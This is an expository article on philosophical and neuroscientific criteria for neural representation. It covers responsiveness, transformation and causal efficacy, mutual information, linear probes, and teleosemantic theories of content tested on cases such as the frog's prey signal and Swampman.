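# What makes a neural state a representation: responsiveness, transformation and causal efficacy

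## What is being asked, and the terms needed to follow it

In the study of minds and brains, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Neuroscientists appeal to representations to explain how an animal finds food or avoids a predator. Computer scientists use the word for what happens inside an artificial neural network, and many philosophers think that representing something is what makes a state mental. Some researchers count a state as a representation if it varies with something in the world, some if it holds information in a form the rest of the system could use, and others only if it helps to produce behaviour. Two laboratories can therefore agree on every measurement of a group of cells and still disagree about what the cells represent.

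A standard experiment in vision research shows how this happens. A monkey watches a patch of moving dots and reports their overall direction, usually by looking at one of two targets. Some of the dots step together in one direction from one video frame to the next, while the computer redraws the rest in random places, like the snow on an untuned television (Huk and Meister, 2012, *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*). The share of dots that move together, called the coherence, sets the difficulty. The computer keeps changing which dots move together, so the monkey does better to pool the motion over the whole patch and over time than to follow a single dot.

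The firing of many cells in the monkey's brain varies with the direction of the dots. In the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex, a typical cell fires most for one direction. Its firing rises in proportion to the coherence when the dots move that way and falls, less steeply, when they move the opposite way. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which responds both to visual targets and to eye movements, cells' firing rises or falls while the monkey is deciding, and changes faster when the motion is stronger. *Decoding Target Distance and Saccade Amplitude from Population Activity* cites Fanini and Assad's finding that about 60 per cent of LIP cells are sensitive to direction. In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025) had monkeys answer by looking at a point on a ring, so that any direction was a possible answer, and gave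 more juice for some answers than for others. They found information about the direction of motion in the activity of both MT and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that other work links to decisions. *Monkey EEG links neuronal color and motion information across species and scales* reports information about motion direction in every cortical area measured, though the amount varied greatly between areas.

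The measurements do not determine which of these cells represent the direction of the dots. One could say that all of them do, that only the MT cells do because their firing follows the display most simply, or that only the cells on which the monkey's answer depends do. Electrical stimulation of MT shifts the monkey's answer, which is a large part of why neuroscientists say that MT represents the direction.

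### Vehicle, content and error

*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) separates two easily confused questions: whether a state is a representation at all and, if so, what it represents. To leave both questions open, *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) calls a measured state of the system an "internal state", whether or not it turns out to represent anything. Examples are the firing rates of a hundred MT cells at one moment and the numbers at one stage of an artificial network.

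If the state does represent something, its content is what it is about, and the vehicle is the physical or numerical state that carries the content. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference with an adding machine. Two physical states of the machine cause a third, and someone who maps the first two to the numbers 2 and 3 can map the third to 5. The numbers are the content, and the physical states, which do all the causing, are the vehicles. In the dots task, the vehicle would be a pattern of firing, and the most obvious reading of its content is something like "the dots are drifting left".

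A state with content of that sort is accurate only under certain conditions, so it can misrepresent, meaning that it can be wrong about what it ought to represent. In Egan's example, a large rat on a dark night sets off an internal state that means *cat*. Egan and Martínez both treat allowing for such error as a requirement on any account of representation.

Nearly everyone also agrees that an account of representation should leave out the colour of a neuron and the state of a single ion channel (a pore in a cell's membrane). Martínez describes a large grey area between these and the clear cases of representation. Activity in the early visual areas, which are among the most intensively studied in neuroscience, falls inside it.

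### Three criteria

A state meets the responsiveness criterion if it varies reliably with some feature of the world or of the input. By this test, the cells in MT, LIP and prefrontal cortex all represent the direction of the dots. Heart rate also represents excitement, since it rises when a person is excited or anxious. Baker and colleagues accept that consequence for the loosest sense of "representation", but few people would call a racing heart a representation in any richer sense.

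A fast heartbeat can influence what an animal does, at least in mice, so it is not merely a by-product of excitement. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, put a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle of mice and used a light on a small vest to drive their hearts at 900 beats per minute in half-second bursts. The mice then avoided the exposed arms of a raised maze. They pressed a lever for water as often as other mice when there was no risk of a shock, but less often once a press carried a one-in-ten chance of one. Anyone who denies that heart rate represents excitement therefore has to appeal to the kind of effect it has or to how it comes about, not to a lack of effects. Tree rings are a clearer case of responsiveness without use. Their number follows the tree's age in normal weather, but, as Martínez points out, nothing in the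 tree uses them as a record of that age.

The second criterion, transformation, requires a state to result from processing that puts information into a form later stages can use. The output of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, is responsive to what kind of object an animal is looking at but fails this criterion. The signals for a cat and a dog differ, but no simple operation on them can sort cats from dogs across all the angles and distances at which either might appear. Later stages of vision have to rework the signals first.

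Causal efficacy is the criterion that a state affects later processing or behaviour. The monkey's visual system may contain a usable record of which way one small cluster of dots is moving, but that record may play no part in the judgement about the whole patch. It would then meet the criterion of transformation but not, for this judgement, causal efficacy. Baker and colleagues mention the opposite case, in which a stroke or a burst of noise alters how a frog snaps at its prey without carrying any information about prey.

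### Mutual information

Responsiveness comes in degrees, and a common measure of it is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest thinking of bits as the average number of yes/no questions one would need to find out a value, so that a fair coin, which one question settles, holds one bit of uncertainty. For a feature X with values x and an internal state Y with values y, the definition is

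I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X before Y is known, H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, and p(x,y) is the probability that x and y occur together. The sum runs over every pair of values. When X and Y are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x) p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is zero.

Suppose the dots move right on half the trials and left on the other half, and a cell fires either strongly or weakly. It fires strongly on 80 per cent of the rightward trials and weakly on 80 per cent of the leftward ones. (Timme and Lapish use the same probabilities for a pair of linked coins.) "Right and strong" and "left and weak" then each have a probability of 0.4, and the two mismatched pairs each have a probability of 0.1. If direction and firing were independent, all four would be 0.25. The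 sum is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or roughly 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits. An observer who starts with one bit of uncertainty about the direction still has about 0.72 bits after seeing how the cell fires, even though a guess based on the firing would be correct 80 per cent of the time.

Unlike representation, mutual information is symmetrical, so the dots carry the same 0.28 bits about the cell as the cell carries about the dots. A cell can represent the dots without the dots representing the cell, and Martínez lists this asymmetry among the widely agreed constraints on representation. The figure would also be the same for a cell that fired strongly on 80 per cent of the *leftward* trials, so it provides no standard for counting one response as right and the other as a mistake.

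Baker and colleagues also point to a theorem of information theory showing that processing cannot increase mutual information. A stage that works only from the retina's output can hold at most as much information about the scene as that output did, and will generally hold less. Judged by mutual information alone, the visual system's processing of the retina's signals therefore achieves nothing at best.

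### Layers, activations and linear decoders

Later stages can still improve the form of the information. This is easiest to see in artificial networks, because a researcher can inspect every number in them.

Such a network does simple calculations in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the output. The numbers the units produce for a given input are their activations, and the activations of a whole layer are an internal state in the sense above.

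The same principle applies to language models, though they are more elaborate. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain that the model first splits its text into tokens ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness") and turns each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers then revise using the surrounding text. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both animals and sport. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, later layers can remove the animal part.

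A decoder, or probe, is a separate model that a researcher trains to predict some feature from a network's internal state. The network stays frozen during this training. A linear decoder multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products, and gives one of two answers depending on whether this weighted sum exceeds a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits linear probes to Alain and Bengio in 2016 and, for a text of many tokens, averages the weighted sums over the tokens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes training a probe on each layer in turn to find the depth at which the feature is easiest to decode. Keller and Eisenmann cite a probe of this general kind, with some preparatory steps, that used the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small language model, to tell true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy.

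Neuroscientists do much the same with cells. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, for example, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) recorded 3,566 LIP neurons in two monkeys during a version of the dots task. They trained a decoder on half of the trials to predict the monkey's final choice and tested it on the other half.

A decoder restricted to a weighted sum tests how information is encoded as well as whether it is present. Suppose two units are each either 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and a feature is present when exactly one of them is 1. The two units together determine whether the feature is present, so they carry one full bit about it, but no linear decoder can recover it. When both units are 0, the weighted sum is 0 and must not exceed the threshold, so the threshold cannot be negative. When only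 one unit is 1, the sum is that unit's weight, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The two weights together then exceed it as well, so the decoder wrongly detects the feature when both units are 1.

Suppose a later layer adds a third unit that is 1 only when both of the others are 1. A linear decoder with weights of 1, 1 and −2 then gets every case right, because the weighted sum is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The third unit puts the information into a usable format, meaning one from which a specified kind of decoder (here, a weighted sum) can extract it. It adds no new information, since its value follows from the other two.

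Format can differ between brain areas in the same way. Ruff and colleagues found that MT encodes the direction of the dots and the reward on offer along separate dimensions of its cells' joint activity, so either can be decoded without knowing the other. In prefrontal cortex these dimensions overlap, and the same activity can correspond to different directions depending on the reward. Both areas respond to direction, but a decoder that ignores reward will read direction more accurately from MT.

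### Three levels

Baker and colleagues, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, acknowledge that perhaps no single concept of representation would satisfy even their own group. They sort existing concepts by four aspects: whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it.

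Useful information is easy to confuse with information in a usable format. The texture of a maze's walls may be easy to decode from a rat's brain activity but useless to the rat while it looks for food, unless it might climb the walls to get out. The retina's output carries useful information about an object's identity, but in a format that is hard to use. Baker and colleagues build three levels from the four aspects, and these levels roughly match the three criteria.

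| Level | What a state needs | Nearest criterion | What counts in the dots task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | A statistical dependence on something that is not a coincidence | Responsiveness | Any activity that varies with direction |
| 2. Usable | Information relevant to a goal, a usable format, or both | Transformation | Activity from which a simple decoder can recover the overall direction |
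| 3. Used | An effect on later stages or on behaviour | Causal efficacy | Activity that contributes to the monkey's answer |

The match is loosest in the middle row. Transformation concerns both how a state came about and what form it has, while Level 2 concerns only the resulting form. Usefulness has no counterpart among the three criteria.

The levels are not strictly nested either. Place cells, which fire when a rodent is at a particular spot, can on one interpretation also represent an imagined route through a maze that a mouse has never run. Baker and colleagues can accept that activity at Level 2 because it may help with a future task, even though there is no present state of the world for it to vary with. Work at Level 3 can show that a state matters to behaviour without establishing its format.

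Baker and colleagues do not treat higher levels as more correct than lower ones, since each suits its own kind of research. An earlier paper with the same first author, *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021), was stricter. It required a neural representation to correlate with its object and contribute to behaviour, the behaviour had to fail without it, and there had to be some purpose by which one could say when it was wrong. By that standard, the correlations reported in most recording studies are only a first step towards showing that a neural state is a representation. Under the 2026 scheme, a researcher who has shown only a correlation may still call the state a representation, provided it is clear which sense is meant.

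## Philosophical arguments about tracking, use and error

A false representation fails to match the world, but so does a state that represents nothing. In *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, Millikan (1991) points out that a theory therefore cannot tell the two apart if it describes only how true representations relate to the world. It also needs a standard for what a state ought to match. The philosophers Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander each looked for that standard in facts about causes, evolution or learning, so that a state could have content without anyone interpreting it.

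### Indication and the disjunction problem

Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from the kind of correlation that the responsiveness criterion requires, but in its strictest form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives a slightly revised version of the definition. A state of type R indicates a condition C if C obtains and

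P(C | R) = 1

as long as certain background conditions hold. Here P(C | R) is the probability of C given that R has occurred. A ringing doorbell, for example, indicates that someone is pressing the button, provided the wiring is sound. Dretske had a reason for demanding certainty. If a probability of 0.95 were enough, a state could indicate each of two independent facts without indicating that both were true, because the probability of both would be only about 0.90.

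Nothing can indicate C when C is not the case, so false indication is impossible by definition. The trouble is clearest when a detector is imperfect. Baker and colleagues use the example of people who see faces in power sockets. Suppose a state in someone's visual system fires a thousand times, 950 times for a face and 50 times for a socket whose holes look like eyes and a mouth. Given that the state fires, the probability of a face is 0.95, so the state does not indicate a face. The probability of a face or a socket is 1, so the state indicates "a face or a socket" and makes no mistake when a socket sets it off. If the fronts of cars start to set it off too, its content becomes "a face, a socket or a car", which is again true every time. Anything that might have counted as an error becomes part of the content. This is called the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to Fodor, because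 logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction.

Relaxing the definition does not help much. With a threshold of 0.95, the state would indicate a face, and the 50 sockets would be exceptions. But it would also indicate "a face or a socket", and more reliably, so the correlation gives no reason to prefer "a face" as the content and count the responses to sockets as errors.

Dretske saw the problem and proposed in the same book that a state gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher corrects the learner's responses. If a socket set the state off later, that would be an error. Fodor replied that a socket would have set it off during the learning period too if one had been in view, so the state was already indicating "a face or a socket". It is also hard to say when learning ends, and an innate detector has no learning period.

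### Functions that can fail

Dretske later argued, in a 1986 paper and in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things can have functions they fail to perform. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why a doctor would call it damaged. Similarly, a state with the function of indicating faces would misrepresent when a socket set it off.

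Teleosemantic theories explain content in terms of functions. Most of them take a trait's function to be whatever earlier traits of the same type did that led natural selection to preserve them. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping kept the ancestors of today's animals alive. Learning can also establish functions, since an animal keeps using a state that has brought it rewards.

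It is hard to say exactly which function a state has. Dretske's own example was ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with magnetic north and so steer them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. Whether this is misrepresentation depends on what the magnetosomes are for. If their function is to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment lies, it seems to be a natural case. But they guided the bacteria to the sediment only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, so selection favoured them for that as well. If that is their function, the bar magnet has caused no error, because the magnetosomes still point along the local field.

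The face detector raises the same question. It may have the function of indicating faces, or of indicating the face-like arrangement of features by which it finds them. Philosophers often call this the problem of distal content: why a state should represent the distant object and not some link in the chain between the object and the brain. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, traces this chain for a flower in a garden. It runs through patterns of light, retinal activity, signals in the optic nerve and activity in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the final state correlates with every link.

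Dretske answered that an animal with determinate representations must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If it can learn to recognise food by sight, then by smell, then by the sound of a tin opening, no fixed list of nearer causes will cover everything that triggers its food state, and only food itself is common to every case. A serious drawback is that an innate state in an animal that cannot learn new ways of detecting things would never misrepresent anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske appears to have dropped the general requirement by 1988, though he still held that learning was necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour. Philosophers also disagree about whether the requirement would have solved the problem.

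### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor rejected teleosemantics and proposed to distinguish right from wrong causes of a state by how those causes depend on one another. He set out this theory, called asymmetric dependence, in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and developed it in *A Theory of Content* (1990). Sockets set off the face state only because faces do and sockets resemble them. If faces stopped setting it off, sockets would stop too. But if a person learned to tell sockets from faces, faces would still set it off. Because the socket link depends on the face link and not the other way round, the state means "face", and it is in error when a socket sets it off.

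This depends on what would happen if one of the links were broken, not on the brain's history. The result can be the same for a brain that evolved and one that somebody built yesterday.

The standing objection is that faces trigger the state by way of certain patterns of light on the retina. Faces would stop triggering it if those patterns did, but the patterns would still trigger it if faces came to look different. By Fodor's own test, then, the state should mean the pattern of light. Fodor could reply, much as Dretske did, that no single pattern is essential to a concept such as *face*, because people can recognise a face through a veil or by touch. He could not give that reply for a simple detector with only one route to its object. Critics also ask why the asymmetry between faces and sockets holds. If the effect of sockets depends on the effect of faces because the state already means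 "face" and the person is trying to pick out faces, the theory is circular.

### What the consumer needs

Many animals flee when a dark shape grows rapidly in their field of view. Baker and colleagues noted in their 2021 paper that the activity that makes them flee may correspond closely to the looming pattern of light, but that the light itself is not dangerous, and most people would say the animal represents danger. Missing a predator is much worse for the animal than a false alarm, so this activity may correlate quite weakly with danger.

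Millikan's theory suits cases like this. She treats a representation as a message between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies her terms to monkey alarm calls. Monkeys respond to the leopard call by running into the trees, to the eagle call by looking up and to the snake call by looking down. On this account, each call is true in the circumstances where the response to it would help the monkey survive. When a beaver slaps the water as a warning, it is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. Inside an animal, the producer might be a sensory system and the consumer a set of mechanisms for movement.

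To find the content of such a signal, one first identifies the consumer's function. One then asks how past signals had to correspond to the world for performing that function to help such consumers survive and spread. Diving in response to a splash helped beavers when there was danger near the splash at the time, so a splash means "danger here, now".

Suppose that nine in ten of a beaver's tail splashes are false alarms. The probability of danger given a splash is then 0.1, far below what Dretske's 1981 definition requires. On Millikan's theory, the splash still means danger if diving in response to the true alarms saved enough beavers to make up for the wasted dives. The theory also addresses the problem of distal content. A frog's signals represent food, rather than light on the retina, because the tongue's strikes feed the frog only if the signals correspond to food.

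Besides food, the frog needs oxygen and gravity to eat successfully, and it is hard to believe that its visual system represents either. Defenders of the theory reply that content includes only conditions specific to the signal, whereas oxygen and gravity are there whether or not the signal occurs. A fly that carries an infection or has a crow next to it is a harder case. Snapping at such a fly did the frog's ancestors no good, so the content of the signal ought to be something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the producer must also have had the function of making signals that corresponded to such a condition. The frog's eye had no such function, because it receives no information about infections or crows. That seems right about the frog, but it relies on what the producer can detect, which played little part in the original theory as many readers understood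 it.

Paul Pietroski raised a similar worry in 1992 with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. To get it, they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise or red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf here", and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski thought this could not be right, because a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to see a red flag. Millikan accepted the consequence. She replied that the property that causes a representation need not be the one it represents. Otherwise, she argued, no tortoise could think that food lies in a certain direction,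 because nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

Nicholas Shea's *Consumers Need Information* (2007) raises a different objection, that Millikan's theory explains very little about why true representations lead to success. On that theory, a frog's signal is true when the conditions that made its snaps successful in the past obtain. Saying that a snap brought the frog a meal because the signal was true therefore comes close to saying that the snap succeeded because the conditions for success were in place. Shea proposed that a simple representation must also carry correlational information about what it represents. A signal would then have to make its content more probable as well as guide successful behaviour, so responsiveness and causal efficacy would both be necessary.

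Millikan replied that the truth of a representation can explain why the behaviour behind which it lies succeeds, without any mention of information. She agreed that simple representational systems rely on information, but thought that Shea had chosen the wrong kind. She proposed instead "locally recurrent natural information", roughly a correlation that persists for a reason within a limited place and time. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the information is needed to explain. Millikan needs it to explain how a producer makes true signals, while Shea needs it to explain why truth leads to success.

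### What the mechanism evolved to respond to

Neander also appealed to natural selection, but applied it to the system that produces a representation rather than the system that uses it. She argued that sensory systems have "response functions", meaning that they were selected for responding to particular things by entering particular states. Selection favoured the visual system partly because red things caused it to enter a certain state, so that state means "red is present". The state is false if something that is not red causes it, as can happen in odd lighting or a colour-contrast illusion.

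Taken alone, this would face the same problem as in the magnetosome case, since selection also favoured responding to the light that red things reflect. Neander answers that the system responded to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse. On her account, the content is whatever comes at the end of this chain of means, which here is the object.

The chain ends sooner than one might expect, because selection can only have favoured a sensitivity that some ancestor had. No kimu's eye ever responded to the absence of snorfs, so the kimu's state means "red", as Pietroski wanted. Infected flies and crows are excluded for the same reason.

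Some of Neander's critics doubt that the rule about means and ends fits the rest of her theory, and Peter Schulte has argued that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell. Others object to her requirement that a property must help cause a state to be part of its content. The visual system often estimates distance from cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it, and it is unclear how the resulting state could represent distance under this requirement. The theory also covers only perception. As Millikan pointed out, tomorrow has never caused a thought about tomorrow, so such thoughts need another account.

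### The frog

The usual test case for these theories comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, which the physiologist Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published in 1959. Small, dark, moving objects trigger certain signals in a frog's visual system, and the frog turns and snaps. The optic tectum, a midbrain region, responds to the moving spot and mediates the capture. Cardboard cut-outs that share only a worm's general shape and movement can trigger prey-catching as effectively as real worms, and frogs will also swallow lead pellets. Philosophers who accept these findings still disagree about what the signal means.

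| Account | What the frog's signal means | Is it false when a pellet sets it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1981) | Whatever sets it off, so "fly or pellet or cut-out…" | No |
| Dretske (1988) | Unsettled, since it indicated food by indicating small dark moving things | Unsettled |
| Fodor | "Small dark moving thing" | No |
| Millikan | "Frog food" | Yes |
| Neander | "Small dark moving thing" | No |

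Fodor gets his answer because flies trigger the signal only by being small, dark and moving. He also used the frog to argue against teleosemantics. Where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing within reach was food. A mechanism for catching food and a mechanism for catching small dark moving things would have made frogs snap at the same targets and leave the same number of descendants, so selection could not have favoured one over the other. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls this indeterminacy one of the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories of content and argues that none of the existing answers works.

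Millikan and Neander both think that selection does settle what the frog's neural state represents, but they focus on different parts of the same evolutionary history. Millikan says the state represents food, since catching small dark moving things helped frogs only because those things were food. Neander says it represents a small dark moving thing, since the frog's eye could react to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition.

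Neander's account seems to leave the frog few ways to be wrong. When the frog swallows a pellet, its signal is true even though the pellet is not food. The signal is false, however, when a frog with damage to its thalamus tries to catch all sorts of things, including the experimenter's hand and its own limbs. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, thinks the content Neander assigns is too thin. He argues that the toad's T5.2 cells, which respond to worm-like shapes, represent prey as well as worm-like features.

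More experiments on frogs are unlikely to decide between the two answers, because both sides already agree on what sets the signal off and how it evolved. Schulte, in *How Frogs See the World*, proposes asking instead which content fits the best scientific explanations of the animal's behaviour, since philosophers' intuitions about frogs are poor evidence. He and Neander think this test counts against Millikan, because in mainstream theories of vision the brain works out an object's surface features first and its deeper properties, such as being edible, only afterwards. If the frog's signal means "food", the account leaves out the surface features. Carolyn Price, who defends a theory close to Millikan's, holds instead that content should make sense of what an animal does, and avoiding snorf is a better reason for a kimu to climb a hill than wanting to see something red.

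Which content we should assign to the frog's signal seems to depend on what we want to explain. "Small dark moving thing" is better for explaining how the frog's brain sorts its visual input, because the eye can supply that content. "Food" is more useful for explaining why frogs have a snapping reflex at all, or why a pond full of pellets is bad for them. Bergman (2021) suggests that teleosemantics could accept that some representations have no single determinate content, and the frog's signal is a good candidate. This would be much harder to accept for a human belief, because the difference between "that is food" and "that is small and dark" is obvious to the person who has it. A person can also check a small dark object in several ways and judge it inedible, whereas the frog's signal only starts a snap.

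Some philosophers still seek a single answer. Millikan returned to the frog case in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024), and later that year Withrington proposed another version of teleosemantics in *Frogs recognize prey* (2024).

### Can an animal's history make its states wrong?

On accounts that rest on selection or learning, a state's content depends on its history. Suppose that molecules in a swamp came together by chance as an exact copy of a living person. This Swampman would walk and talk like the original, but his states would have no history and so, on most versions of teleosemantics, no content. Many people find that hard to believe. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, tries to reconcile the two sides by letting Swampman's states acquire content once his structures have a suitable causal reason for continuing to exist.

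A biologist might reasonably ignore Swampman because he is imaginary, but Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, raises a related complaint about ordinary animals. Rama asks whether teleosemantics uses evolution to explain something that should be explained by how the individual works now. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, hold that it does. The flies that earlier frogs ate are not inside the frog, and they can play no part in what its brain does next. Only an outside observer who knew the history could say that a dot on a screen had fooled the frog.

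Millikan and Neander could fairly answer that they never meant history to act on neurons. The vehicle has the causal effects, as in Egan's adding machine, and history determines only what the vehicle is about. But this makes it harder to see what content contributes to an explanation of behaviour. Piccinini thinks teleosemantics is the most successful account available, but regards the causal role of content as the problem it has done least to solve.

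Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya want the standard of error to lie inside the system. On their view, a state represents a snake if the system has expectations about snakes, such as that they can move and bite, and could discover from later evidence that the thing on the path was a piece of rope. They built a small simulated network of this kind, in which a unit for salt becomes active at the sight of something white and error units switch it off if the taste is not salty. By this standard, a network that simply passes its input forward through layers makes no mistake of its own when it calls a young face with painted wrinkles "old". It is responding to wrinkles that are there, and its answer is wrong only by the standard of the people who wanted it to judge age.

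That would rule out much of what neuroscientists and computer scientists call representation, and probably the frog's signal too, if a frog can never find out that a dot on a screen was not a fly. The requirement does distinguish animals that can discover their errors from those that only suffer from them. But it is doubtful that an animal must be able to discover an error in order to make one, since people hold many false beliefs that nothing in their lives will ever correct.

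### Errors under the three criteria

Baker and colleagues accept several kinds of error rather than seeking a single account, with at least one kind for each concept of representation that allows error. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that face-like objects and real faces produce exactly the same response in the fusiform face area (FFA), a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. The case is idealised, because the study from which they took the objects found differences in that response.

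If responsiveness is the only criterion, the FFA represents "a face or a face-like object", and the disjunction problem remains. The same criterion fails for a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes left to right. At first the wearer reaches to the left for things that are on the right, so the visual system seems to misrepresent where things are. But flipping an image destroys no information, so the mutual information between the scene and the wearer's visual states is the same with the glasses on or off.

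The transformation criterion allows for error in two ways. The first requires specifying a task. If the FFA's job is to help identify other people, a response to a socket fails at that job, even if sockets reliably produce it. This is close to Dretske's function of indicating, except that a researcher chooses the task, and the choice need not depend on history. Another researcher who described the task differently could find no error in the same response, and Baker and colleagues concede that nothing at this level settles which researcher is right.

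The other way is to specify a decoder. A complicated decoder might perfectly separate the patterns of activity that faces and sockets produce, while the best linear decoder classifies a few sockets as faces. Those few can count as misrepresentations. In the two-unit example from the previous section, the best linear decoder gets only three of the four combinations right, so a system limited to linear decoding would be wrong at least a quarter of the time, even though its own state fully determines the right answer.

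Under causal efficacy, the researcher starts from something that went wrong and looks for the error behind it. If someone grasps at empty air, the researcher looks for an internal state that had the effect it would have had if an object had been there. Hallucinations fit this pattern well. The socket also fits if the FFA's response leads someone to greet the socket or to remember having seen a face. If the response has no such effect, there is no error of this kind to explain, although the decoder may still have made an error.

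The prism glasses case then looks different, because information about where things are survives throughout the wearer's visual system in a form that could guide the hand correctly. The reaching system uses that information wrongly, which Baker and colleagues call misuse. They treat misuse as a further kind of misrepresentation, but the example could also support the view that the visual state is accurate and the arm acts on it wrongly. Which description is better depends on what fixes the content of the visual state. If the content is fixed by the correlation that holds while the glasses are on, the state is accurate and the reaching system uses it wrongly. If it is fixed by what the reaching system has long needed from states of that kind, as on Millikan's account, the state means "on the left" and is false.

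The answer can also change with time. With enough practice, the wearer's reaching system adjusts, and the same visual state leads to a reach to the correct place. On an account that lets learning establish functions, that state then means "on the right". Baker and colleagues describe a similar but slower change in the visual word form area, a region that reading depends on. It may have evolved to represent faces and objects, but in someone who can read, its response to a printed word does not misrepresent the word as a face.

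## Philosophical arguments about format, resemblance and explanatory work

Dretske, Fodor, Millikan and Neander mostly ask what a representation is about. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey thinks the first question is what a physical state has to do inside a system to serve as a representation at all. As a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, he asked people who worked on artificial neural networks how the units inside them were supposed to function as representations. They often shrugged and asked what else the units could be doing.

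### The job-description challenge

Ramsey calls his question the job-description challenge. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates it with a physiologist who announces that kidneys use representations to filter blood. When someone asks how, the physiologist describes the kidney's filtering units and the hormones that act on them. This explains the filtering but gives no reason to call any of it representation. Ramsey likewise demands that when cognitive scientists call a state a representation, this should explain something that calling it a reliable causal relay would not.

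Ramsey thinks that feature-detecting cells fail this test. Some cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), for example, fire when an edge at a particular angle is in view. Ramsey calls such states "receptors" because something in the world reliably activates them. But a gun's firing pin responds just as reliably to the trigger, and the gunmaker put it there for that reason. It therefore meets Dretske's 1988 conditions, as Sprevak (2011) explains in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, though nobody would say that it represents the pull of the trigger. The immune system also reacts reliably to infections without, on the face of it, representing them. Ramsey argues that if reliable response were enough, the claim that thinking involves representations would be true but "remarkably boring".

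Ramsey accepts that some theories of the mind involve representations, mainly older ones in which the brain solves a problem by manipulating symbols that model the problem. He objects that neuroscientists and network researchers kept using the word after they had moved to theories that don't require representations. If he is right, much of their work is closer to behaviourism than they think.

Chirimuuta, in *Evaluating Neural Representations*, replies that the word "representation" is useful even for a V1 cell. The cell's firing has countless causes, including the activity of other cells, the response of the retina and the mechanism that generates each impulse. A neuroscientist who wants to know how brain activity makes intelligent action possible cares mostly about the edge in the world, and saying that the cell represents an edge justifies leaving out the causes in between. Chirimuuta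 compares this with the biologist Ernst Mayr's two explanations of why a warbler migrates. Hormonal changes explain why it left on a particular day, while the food at its destination explains why warblers migrate at all. This is a good defence of how neuroscientists talk, but Chirimuuta deliberately leaves open whether neural representations exist, so Ramsey could accept the defence and still hold that the cell is a relay.

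Sprevak's own, more ambitious reply is that Ramsey considers the edge detector in isolation, whereas neuroscientists treat it as part of a larger model of the scene. In that model, the detector's firing stands in for the edge when the brain works out what is where, which helps to explain why a person who relies on the model succeeds. The detector might get its content from what it responds to, but count as a representation because of how later stages use it.

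The firing pin also has effects, so a representation must be used in a special way. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* proposes that receptors count as representations only in systems we think of as organisms, which excludes guns but does not obviously exclude immune systems. A more promising idea is that representations help a system cope with variation. Ward's *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026) describes Tyler Burge's version, in which perception begins when a system can, for instance, register an object's size as constant while its distance changes.

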